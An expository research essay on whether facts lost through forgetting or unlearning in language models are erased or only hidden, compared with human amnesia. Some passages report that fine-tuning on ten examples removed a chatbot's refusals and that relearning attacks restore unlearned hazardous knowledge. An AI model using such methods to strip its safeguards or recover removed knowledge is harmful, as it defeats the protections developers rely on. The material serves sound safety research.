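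To see what remained, they retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was close to 100% for copies taken early in the training on new people and 96% for copies taken at the end. The biographies were invented independently, so the model could not have inferred one person's birthday from another's. It had kept nearly all of the facts but had lost the ability to use them in its answers, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

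*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) makes it clearer how a network can lose access to so many facts at once. For each kind of question, such as a person's hometown, the researchers split the possible answers into two lists. They invented two groups of people, one with answers from the first list and one with answers from the second. Once the model had learned both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group fell to 12%, then partly recovered, although they never trained the model on that group again. A slow, lasting decline followed.

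An invented example shows what happened at the low point. Suppose the model originally scores a woman's true hometown, Boston, at 5, Denver at 3 and Lima at 2. Boston and Denver are on the first list of cities, and Lima is on the second. Training on the new people adds 4 to every city on the second list, whoever the question is about. The model now answers "Lima", with a score of 6, but still ranks Boston above Denver. In the experiment, the correct answer still ranked first within its own list for 86% of the old facts.

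Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified network, in which the internal representation h of an old fact at first changes at the rate

rate of change of h = −α × δ

Here δ is the average error signal from the new facts, and α measures how much the questions about old and new facts have in common. Both are the same for every old fact, so all the old facts move in the same direction and stay distinct from one another. Further training partly reverses this shared shift because it also interferes with the new facts. Smaller changes that differ for each fact keep accumulating and cause the permanent damage.

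The method also worked on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on invented people cut its recall of a set of old facts from 87% to 28%. The researchers then removed the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix, and recall rose to 77% without retraining. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Palit and colleagues also traced the shared shift to particular weights. In a small transformer without MLP layers, the value-output weights accounted for 84% of it and the query-key weights for 11%. In one with MLP layers, the value-output and MLP weights accounted for about half each, and the query-key weights for only 3%. This agrees well with Peng's finding that query-key updates do the least harm to old facts. But Palit and colleagues count the value-output weights among the network's memories because those weights write content,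 whereas Peng and colleagues describe the role of those weights as access. On Palit's account, the model can still find the old fact, but a bias toward other answers overrides it, so "access" may cover more than one kind of failure.

An earlier study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), suggests that less survives. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on new invented people, and its recall of the old ones collapsed. Its attention patterns, meaning which words the model drew on, hardly changed, and a small MLP with no attention showed the same collapse. The researchers concluded that the new facts had corrupted the old ones in the MLP layers. Mixing in old data helped only partly.

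Stable attention patterns are evidence that the query-key weights did not cause the forgetting, but they don't show whether the value-output weights did. A collapse in an MLP does not prove that facts were erased, because Palit's simplified network also has no attention and its old facts could be recovered. Zucchet is also one of Palit's coauthors, and the later experiments distinguish hidden facts from eroded ones, while the earlier experiments did not. All of this forgetting was a side effect of learning something else, and deliberate unlearning could leave less of the old knowledge behind.

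### The same test on a pretrained model

Peng and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model released in 2024. They chose a weak model to leave room for improvement. One of the skills was code execution, in which the model reads a short program and predicts its output. For factual recall, they used general-knowledge questions that the model could answer from its weights alone.

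| Weights updated | Known facts still recalled after training on code execution | New facts recalled after training on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value-output | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| All of these | 4.6% | 93.7% |

On code execution, the query-key version reached 29.4%, the value-output version 29.2% and the MLP version 21.1%. The query-key version could learn to trace a program but could hardly learn facts, so the double dissociation in learning is much sharper here than in the artificial task.

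One result reversed in Qwen, where value-output updates did less harm to old facts than MLP updates. In the small model, they had done more. Peng and colleagues suggest that real programs and conversations contain incidental reminders of facts, which would protect access just as the 1% of old sequences did. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some of the gap between 67.2% and 6.8% may reflect how many weights could change rather than which ones. Qwen has many times more MLP weights than query-key weights, and the researchers did not run a version with equal numbers for this model. The set of known facts was also small, since Qwen had correctly answered only 1,683 of 14,267 questions on the largest of the three lists, and far fewer on the others.

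### How close the parallel with patients is

These experiments weaken the objection from shared weights. Different groups of a transformer's weights have partly different functions, and changing one group can make the model lose far fewer facts than changing another. This meets part of the weaker standard for a counterpart to human memory systems, which requires only that abilities be separable within shared weights.

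The separation is much less complete in the transformer than in the brain. H.M. lost most of his hippocampus and could still learn new skills. In the transformer, according to Peng and colleagues, removing any one part destroys both the memorized sequences and the search procedure. Each part can also learn either task to some extent. Their double dissociation appears only when all the parts keep working and just one can change. This is milder than a brain injury and resembles having a hippocampus that still functions but can no longer form new connections.

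The abilities that survived were also skills, much like reading mirror writing. None of the tasks measured whether the model still preferred, avoided or refused anything, so they are not direct evidence of whether a disposition like that of Claparède's patient would survive.

In another task, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen to answer from a passage even when the passage contradicted what it had learned, which is partly a matter of which source the model relies on. When they then taught it new facts through the MLP layers, it kept most of its performance on code and on turning conversations into software commands, but not on this task. They think the new facts competed with the passages. If so, a tendency in how to use facts may be harder to separate from the facts than a skill is.

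Zheng and colleagues also tested a real disposition in the chatbot Llama 2 7B, which refused every harmful request in their test. Training on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant reduced its refusals to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals brought them back to about 99%. They treat this as another case of spurious forgetting, but the inference is weaker than it was for the biographies, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse in general, while ten people's birthdays can't teach it anyone else's. To rule that out, someone would have to use the same ten examples to train a model that had never learned to refuse, then measure how often it refused harmful requests.

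## A weight edit that reduces factual recall and spares reasoning

Peng and colleagues compared whole groups of weights, such as all the MLP layers. Facts and skills might also be separable within a single MLP matrix. In October 2025, Jack Merullo and three colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, described an edit to a few such matrices. It removed most of a language model's ability to recite memorized text and some of its factual recall, but left its logical reasoning almost unchanged. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* relates the work to Karpathy's suggestion that developers find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls its "cognitive core".

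### Loss curvature

Curvature describes how quickly a model's loss, or prediction error, rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. In a long, narrow valley, the ground rises steeply across the valley and hardly at all along it. For a small move of size d in a direction with curvature c, the loss rises by roughly

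½ × c × d²

A move of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the loss if c is 100, but only 0.005 if c is 1.

When a model has memorized a text word for word, its loss on that text is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights disrupts its recall. But averaging over many texts can make that curvature look small. Suppose a sample has 1,000 texts, and one weight direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 2 for each. Another direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the other 999. The averages are 2 and 0.1, so the second direction looks flat even though it is very sharp for the memorized text.

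### How the edit works

A large model has too many weights for an exact calculation of its curvature, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran the model on a sample of its training text and recorded the signals entering a weight matrix and how sensitive the loss was to the signals leaving it. These records yield a set of input directions and a set of output directions. Each input direction has a number μ, which is larger if the signals along it are usually strong. Each output direction has a number λ, which is larger if the loss is sensitive to changes along it.

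The matrix is a sum of components, each of which connects one input direction j to one output direction i. The curvature mass of a component is

m<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> × μ<sub>j</sub>

The researchers ranked the components by this number, kept the largest ones that together made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

In an invented example, a small matrix has two output directions, with λ values of 4 and 1, and two input directions, with μ values of 3 and 2. Its four components have masses of 12, 8, 3 and 2, for a total of 25. To keep at least 60% of the total, or 15, the edit keeps the two largest components and deletes the other two.

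This procedure does not need a list of things to forget, although the researchers used some memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete.

### What the model lost and kept

The main test used OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with 32 MLP layers. The researchers edited two of the three matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature mass.

| Kind of task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
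|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual recall | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare because they use the same trivia questions. The model's score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 when it had to answer from its weights alone, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still understand the questions and find answers in a text, so most of the loss was in factual recall.

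The edit reduced recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy fell by 78% of its original level for the rarest kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, but changed by a few percentage points at most for common kinds, such as a country's largest city. The ranking by frequency is rough because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the result agrees with Bullinaria's simulations, in which frequent items outlasted rare ones.

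After the edit, the model made arithmetic mistakes. One problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. Their reasoning was the same word for word up to the final sum, which the original model gave as 260 and the edited one as 220.

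Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized many sums as if they were facts, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks need. If the second explanation is right, the deleted components were used for calculation as well as for memory.

The edit can also uncover knowledge that memorization had overridden. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures, 10% of which had random wrong labels, and it memorized most of those labels. After a similar edit, it gave the memorized label for only 3.5% of the mislabeled pictures, compared with 81.6% before, and the correct label for 66.5%, compared with 10.5% before. The training data did not include the correct labels for those pictures, so the correct answers must have come from what the classifier had learned from the others.

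### Separable directions within shared matrices

These results weaken the objection from shared weights further than the comparison of layers did. Recitation and reasoning both use the same MLP matrices, and nobody designed any part of those matrices for either. But memorized content and general mechanisms depend largely on different directions in the matrices, so an edit can reduce one and mostly spare the other. A direction can involve every weight in a matrix, so two functions can be separable even when they share the same weights.

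But this dissociation runs in only one direction, so factual recall could simply be more fragile than reasoning. Merullo and colleagues found a little evidence against that explanation when they compared the curvature edit with another method, BalancedSubnet, which learns which weights to switch off so that a model can no longer recite a given list of texts. After the BalancedSubnet edit, OLMo kept 97% or more of its score on two tests of factual recall but fell from 84.0% to 66.4% on a reasoning test about sports. The curvature edit lowered the factual scores to 83% and 74% of their original levels but left the sports score almost unchanged at 83.2%.

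This does not establish a double dissociation. The model edited with BalancedSubnet sometimes produced nonsense, repeating the word "measure" over and over, which could lower its reasoning score even if its reasoning were undamaged. Its score on a third factual test also fell almost to zero.

The curvature edit did not cleanly remove facts either. The model kept about three-quarters or more of its factual recall. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next piece of ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general harm. Accuracy also fell sharply on a few tasks in a suite of difficult reasoning problems, including a drop from 62.4% to 39.6% on one that involves counting objects. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and admits that it can be heavy-handed. The researchers also do not claim to have erased the memorized text, which may return with further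 training.

### How far the separation generalizes

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea independently on networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. When they kept just the 45 or so most sharply curved directions in the first layer, the classifier recognized ordinary pictures nearly as well as before but got less than 30% of the noise images right. They found no such separation in the last layer, where accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

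The researchers also trained small transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. Early in training, the transformers could infer rules they hadn't been trained on, but they later memorized the training rules and became worse at new ones. Deleting flat directions from an MLP layer reversed about half of this decline but reduced performance on the memorized rules. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse, which is consistent with the different roles that other methods have found for attention and MLP layers.

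The most important result for the amnesia analogy from Bernstein and colleagues is that whether a direction in the weights counts as flat depends on which examples the researcher averages over. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. When they measured curvature on correctly labeled pictures only, the steepest directions across the whole network favored the true task over the memorized errors. When they included the mislabeled pictures, they found this separation only in some individual layers. They warn that the pattern may also change in larger models.

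### Refusal, character and values

The tests on OLMo all measured abilities. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have deleted low-curvature components from a chat model and then measured its refusals, character or values. It is therefore unknown whether dispositions like these would survive the edit, and there are arguments on both sides.

A disposition that affects almost every reply, such as a polite tone, should have high curvature if the researcher averages over conversations, so the edit should spare it. Refusal is a harder case. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety behavior depends on a few directions with sharp curvature, but they define that curvature using examples of safety behavior, which are rare in ordinary training text.

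The same edit could spare or destroy refusal, depending on how many texts in the sample contain requests that the model should refuse. In an invented example, a direction has a curvature of 500 for such requests and 0 for everything else. If one text in 10,000 contains such a request, the average is 0.05 and the edit would probably delete the direction. If one in ten does, the average is 50 and the edit would probably keep it.

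Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, worked with three chat models whose safety training tends to weaken when developers fine-tune them for other tasks. Their method makes harmful replies less likely and favors changes in directions that are flat for the ordinary tasks. Afterwards the models gave harmful replies to 0%, 3.0% and 1.5% of 382 dangerous requests, and their performance on other tasks changed little. If refusal can be strengthened along directions that matter little to ordinary text, deleting those directions might also weaken it.

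Bach and colleagues go further and propose that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it. Their evidence is that a model's losses on different harmful texts kept nearly the same pattern after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.995. This pattern shows which harmful texts are easy or hard for the model to predict, not whether it refuses to write them.

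Adding facts in flat directions seems to do little harm to a chat model. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature on Wikipedia text and used the flat directions to write 3,000 new facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edited model gave the new answer to 80.5% of the questions in one test. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.3 to 67.9, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 50.7 to 50.5.

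These two scores are the experiment's closest measure of a disposition, and they are encouraging. But the model's score on math problems also held up, rising from 73.5 to 76.0, whereas math was among the abilities that declined most when Merullo and colleagues deleted flat components from OLMo. Moving a little way along a flat direction is evidently much milder than deleting everything in it, so we can't use the experiment to predict what deletion would do to truthfulness. A later version of *CrispEdit* adds "safety unlearning tasks", but those edits target safety-related behavior itself, so they don't show whether a disposition survives the loss of facts.

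The nearest evidence about character comes from a different kind of edit. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to be impolite, collected its replies, and used existing unlearning methods to train it not to give such replies. With one method, a measure of how much of the reference replies the model could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the score for suppressing the impolite persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, so the model was still rude when told to be, using different words.

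This only loosely resembles a disposition outlasting its content. The instruction to be rude was still in the prompt, so the persona did not have to survive as a default tendency. The model had also lost particular replies rather than facts about the world, and by another measure it had not lost many of them, since it still predicted 80% of their tokens correctly when given the preceding text. Two other methods scored much higher on suppressing the persona, above 70, but only because they left the model unable to write a coherent reply.

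Some dispositions may be hard to isolate in the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested three weight edits meant to remove the misaligned tendency from models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, and none worked. In one, the component the researchers had linked to the bad persona made up only 0.3% of the total change in the weights, and subtracting it reduced misalignment no more than subtracting a random component of the same size. If the tendency is spread widely across the weights, it might well survive an edit aimed at facts. But the researchers may not have found the directions it depends on, in which case an edit aimed at something else could still remove it by accident.

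## Whether unlearned facts are erased or hidden

Unlike the curvature edit, unlearning methods aim to remove particular facts from a model. Developers may use them to delete private details at a person's request, or to remove some of a public model's information about making weapons. A researcher could also use unlearning to test the amnesia analogy, by removing facts and checking whether the model's dispositions survive, but the result would mean little if the facts were still in the weights and the model had only stopped producing them.

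### Three families of methods

The simplest approach runs training backwards. Where ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, gradient ascent raises it:

new w = w + η × ∂L/∂w

For "The capital of France is", this makes "Paris" less probable at every step. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no built-in stopping point and can soon damage the model's other knowledge. Most versions therefore also train the model on a retain set, a collection of texts whose content it should keep. A variant called negative preference optimization scales down the updates as the fact becomes less likely. With its adjustable setting at 1, the updates fall to about 18% of their initial strength when the text's probability is a tenth of its initial value, and to 2% when it is a hundredth.

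Other methods disturb the model's internal representations. As a model processes a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its hidden state h on the target texts moves toward a multiple of u, by making this quantity small:

‖h − c × u‖²

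Here c sets how far out the target lies. The later layers receive something close to noise when the forbidden subject comes up, while the method is meant to leave the hidden states for other texts unchanged. A related method, MLP Breaking, pushes the MLP layers' outputs on target texts to be at right angles to their original outputs.

A third family of methods trains the model on wrong answers. To make a model unlearn that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, a developer might train it on sentences that give 1949 and other wrong years. Some developers instead train the model to decline. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced JensUn++, a method that trains a model to reply that it can't verify the information when asked about a forgotten topic.

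Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning methods by their intended effect in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Gradient ascent is meant to remove knowledge, while disturbing representations and training on wrong answers are meant only to suppress it. They cite recent findings that many of the methods meant to remove knowledge may also only suppress it.

### What a model's answers can't show

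Peleg and colleagues tested how far forgetting depends on the wording of a question. They took 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question elicited it. When asked directly, for instance how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, a small Llama model gave 92% of the facts before unlearning and 4% after unlearning with RMU. When the researchers added indirect questions, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, the figure after unlearning rose to 80%.

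With reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, it reached 100%. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who knows that Challenger broke apart can answer the question without knowing how long after liftoff it happened. The indirect questions are better evidence, because the model had to supply the missing fact.

JensUn++ did much better. Only 4% of the facts could be recovered with any kind of question, and none could when the training questions were more varied. But a model that had learned to decline to answer very consistently would produce the same result even if it still held every fact.

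*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this worry. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Training can make the decoder insensitive to a fact, so that almost no information about it reaches the output. But how much information remains in the hidden states depends only on the backbone.

Researchers who look inside a model and restore a lost ability have not proved that the forgotten data left a trace. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that classifiers scoring 0% on the classes they were supposed to have forgotten could be fully restored. But models retrained without the forgotten data also had high restoration rates, because useful general features from pretraining survived. A better test needs facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

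### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a test, starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then

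I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth 1 bit. If someone who had the unlearned weights could work out the right year 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would be left, so the weights would still carry about 0.53 bits.

Requiring a model to retain no information about a fact is much stricter than requiring it to give a wrong answer. A model that reliably picks the wrong one of two years still retains the full bit of information about which is right, since anyone who knew its answers were reversed could work out the right year. Training on wrong answers risks producing such a model.

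The definition only works for questions that are nearly impossible to guess, and nobody can check it directly, because there is only one history to train on. Deeb and Roger used a relearning test to estimate whether a model meets it. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They made a model unlearn both sets, retrained it on T alone, and tested it on V. The facts in T can't teach the model those in V, so any fact in V that the model recovers must have been hidden. The earlier experiments on invented biographies and random sequences applied the same reasoning to accidental forgetting.

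Other researchers measure how quickly a model relearns the removed facts themselves. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes this measure and combines gradient ascent with added noise to slow relearning. Deeb and Roger object that such a measure has no reliable baseline. If a model relearns a fact in 50 steps, the fact may have been hidden, or the model may just learn fast. A method could also score well by making the model harder to train without removing the facts.

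### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger applied gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, a model released that year. Three of their collections held facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general-knowledge exam, and questions about hazardous subjects. They reported a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

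The recovery rate for the supposedly removed dates was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one test, RMU was strengthened until accuracy on that material fell to 25%, and the dates could still be recovered.

The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because the questions were multiple choice with four options. If the original model scores 70%, a model that has lost everything will still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the information was still there, but the remaining fifth might have been removed.

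The fourth collection, made up of invented names and birth years, gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught these facts to the model by fine-tuning, then applied the unlearning methods. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable. With the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored as much as 31.2% on V after being retrained on T.

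Those two methods may have erased the birthdays, or the test may have missed them. Retraining on T should work best when a model has one general tendency to withhold birthdays, which a few examples can undo. It might fail if unlearning hid each person's birthday separately. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model whose facts they knew to be hidden. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. They also made it keep other people's birthdays, so it could not stop answering all birthday questions. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

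This makes erasure the more likely explanation for the two methods, though the setup was artificial. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on freshly taught facts will make unlearning look more effective than it is, since most of what developers want to remove comes from pretraining.

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a chatbot much of its manner. If late learning is generally easier to remove, a chatbot's older facts may be more durable than its character. That would fit the amnesia analogy poorly, because the opposite happened to Claparède's patient. But a test on one set of invented birthdays is too little evidence that late learning is generally easier to remove.

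### Why a few facts bring back the rest

The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for it and a method that does considerably better on the same kind of test.

They recorded the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the target texts. Most of the variation lay along a few directions, the dominant components, which many texts share. The rest was spread over a long tail of minor components that are more specific to individual texts. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change in the minor ones. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

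1 − e<sup>−kσ²n</sup>

where σ² is the variance along the component, n is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. Suppose k × n is 0.03. A component with a variance of 100 recovers by 95%, while one with a variance of 1 recovers by 3%.

This would explain how retraining on T restores V. If unlearning has shifted all the facts in the same direction, reversing the shift for some of them also reverses it for the others. Palit and colleagues found a similar shared shift in accidental forgetting.

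Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, which steers the changes into the minor ones. They combined it with a 2025 method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after unlearning and again after retraining on the other facts. Guessing would give about 25%.

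| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The scores in the last row are close to guessing even after retraining, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.1% by little more than a point at most. Much of the improvement came from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

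These facts come from pretraining, and the evidence that they were removed is much better than anything Deeb and Roger found for such facts. I still hesitate to call them erased.

MCU concentrates its changes in directions specific to individual texts, and a relearning test is most likely to miss facts that are hidden one at a time. Results from an artificial model that Deeb and Roger built suggest that the test can find some of these facts, but they don't show whether it can do so when the unlearning method is designed to resist retraining.

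*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that resistance to relearning depends on which weights unlearning changes as well as how much it changes them. The paper proposes a score that is high when an update mainly changes weights that matter for the target facts and spares those that matter for everything else. If the score predicts resistance as well as the paper proposes, the target facts and other knowledge must depend on partly different weights, which would be further evidence against a strong version of the shared-weights objection.

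*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's hidden states much more on prompts about a forgotten person or thing than on ordinary prompts. One measure of how much target text the model would still produce fell by 95.6%, but another fell by only 30.8%. The change in hidden states shows that the method does more than teach the model to refuse, but it is weak evidence of erasure, because RMU also changes hidden states greatly and leaves most facts recoverable.

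### Facts that later learning pushed aside

Models also lose facts without unlearning, when they learn new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the small model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, training repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, it used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

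After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts in the first condition and 46% in the second. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, the model retained less than 10% when the researchers taught those facts as repeated statements and more than 44% when they used varied examples, regardless of how the model had learned the original fact.

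The researchers then looked for traces of the facts that the model could no longer use. They measured the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact, and rescaled it so that 0 was the value before learning and 1 was the value just after. In the repeated-statement condition, the median score was 0.69 across the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact. If a statement had risen from −60 to −20 when the model learned it, a score of 0.69 would put it at about −32, still far more likely than before learning. Of the model's wrong answers, 68.8% contained content from a fact it had learned later.

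This looks like newer knowledge blocking older knowledge. But O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence indirect, since it rests on one statement per fact and they did not show that the model could recover the answers. Part of the 69% may instead come from the model adapting to the style of these invented statements, which would make it assign all of them a higher probability. Comparing each true statement with a copy that has one detail changed would help separate the two explanations.

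### The same dispute about amnesia

Psychologists debated this question long before language models existed. In the nineteenth century, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot pointed out that an amnesic patient's memories might have been erased, or might persist but no longer come to mind. He concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses" (quoted in de Hoz, Martin and Morris, 2004, *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*).

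Squire's view that amnesia after hippocampal damage is mainly a failure to form and keep lasting memories is still influential. Some of the most striking evidence against this view comes from mice. Knight (2015), in *Researchers find “lost” memories*, reports an experiment by Tomás Ryan, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT. They genetically engineered mice so that the hippocampal cells active during one experience would respond to light. They shocked the mice in a box, then gave some of them a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which the brain normally needs to stabilize a memory. When the mice returned to the box the next day, the drugged ones froze in fear much less than the others.

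The team then put the mice in a different box and switched on the light. Both groups froze to the same extent, so the drugged mice still had the memory. But the sight of the original box didn't bring it back, and they still showed amnesia when they returned there a day later.

Freezing shows only that a mouse is afraid, but another of the team's experiments suggests that facts survive the drug along with the feeling. The team tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box, gave the mice the drug, and later shocked them in a second box while light activated the tagged cells. The mice then feared the harmless box, where they had never been shocked, so the cells must have kept information about that box.

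The tagged cells in the drugged mice lacked the strengthened synapses that normally follow learning, but they were still preferentially connected to the right downstream cells. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that strong synapses make it accessible. A transformer's MLP layers have no real equivalent of a connection pattern separate from connection strengths, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next and only the strengths vary.

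In animals, as in networks, a memory that recovers may not have survived intact. *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that a treatment may destroy most of a memory and that later learning may then build on what is left. De Hoz and colleagues addressed this problem in rats with a method nearly the same as the relearning test. They trained the rats to find a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water, then destroyed part of the hippocampus. Two weeks after training, the rats searched no better than chance. At the end of that test, the platform appeared either in its old place or on the opposite side of the pool.

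An hour later the rats searched in the old place just as much whichever location they had seen the platform in. A rat can't learn the right place from a platform in the wrong one, just as a model can't learn the facts in V from those in T. Healthy rats that had seen the platform in the new place shifted some of their searching toward it. Rats with almost no hippocampus left never recovered the memory, either because it was gone or because they needed the hippocampus to use it.

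Neither animal study gives much reason to revive Claparède's theory for patients whose hippocampus is largely destroyed, since they are closer to the rats that never recovered. The mouse experiment explains only one kind of drug-induced amnesia, and the wider dispute continues, though Knight reports that Tonegawa thinks the experiment answers the question about the nature of amnesia. In *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, Gisquet-Verrier (2022) says that Ryan and Paul Frankland later extended the idea to ordinary forgetting, which they attribute to reduced access to memories. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, a study of people, argues that stored memories themselves degrade.

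The two hypotheses are not equally easy to test. In *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, an editorial for a 2006 journal issue on the dispute, Karim Nader asked supporters of storage failure whether anyone can prove that a memory is absent, and supporters of retrieval failure whether anything could refute their view. A memory that doesn't return might still do so with a better reminder. Relearning tests have the same weakness. Network researchers have some advantages, since they can copy a model, try many tests on the copies and compare the results with a model that never learned the facts.

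### What a surviving disposition would show

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model is still wary when a user asks about mixing them. The model would resemble the woman who refused to shake hands. If the facts are erased, the wariness must depend on something else, perhaps a general habit of caution around chemicals. If they are only hidden, they may still affect the model's internal activity and cause the wariness, even though they never appear in an answer. The model would then have knowledge it can't state, so the case would not show affect without knowledge.

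The same would be true of Claparède's patient if he was right that she still had the memory of the pin.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RMU lowered the chat model Zephyr-7B's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 54.4% to 26.5%. Its scores on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA hardly changed (39.0 to 37.4 and 55.0 to 55.1). The lower hazardous-knowledge score doesn't establish that the model lost the facts. The paper acknowledges that its own related methods may not truly erase knowledge, which can return with relearning. The steady TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence about the effects of losing facts, because TruthfulQA has little to do with the hazardous facts and there was no particular reason for those scores to fall even if the facts had gone.

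The unlearning method can also distort the result. Training on wrong answers teaches a model to state falsehoods, so if it becomes less truthful afterwards, the loss of facts might not be the reason. Teaching refusal distorts the result in the opposite direction, since the training itself makes the model look cautious about the forgotten subject.

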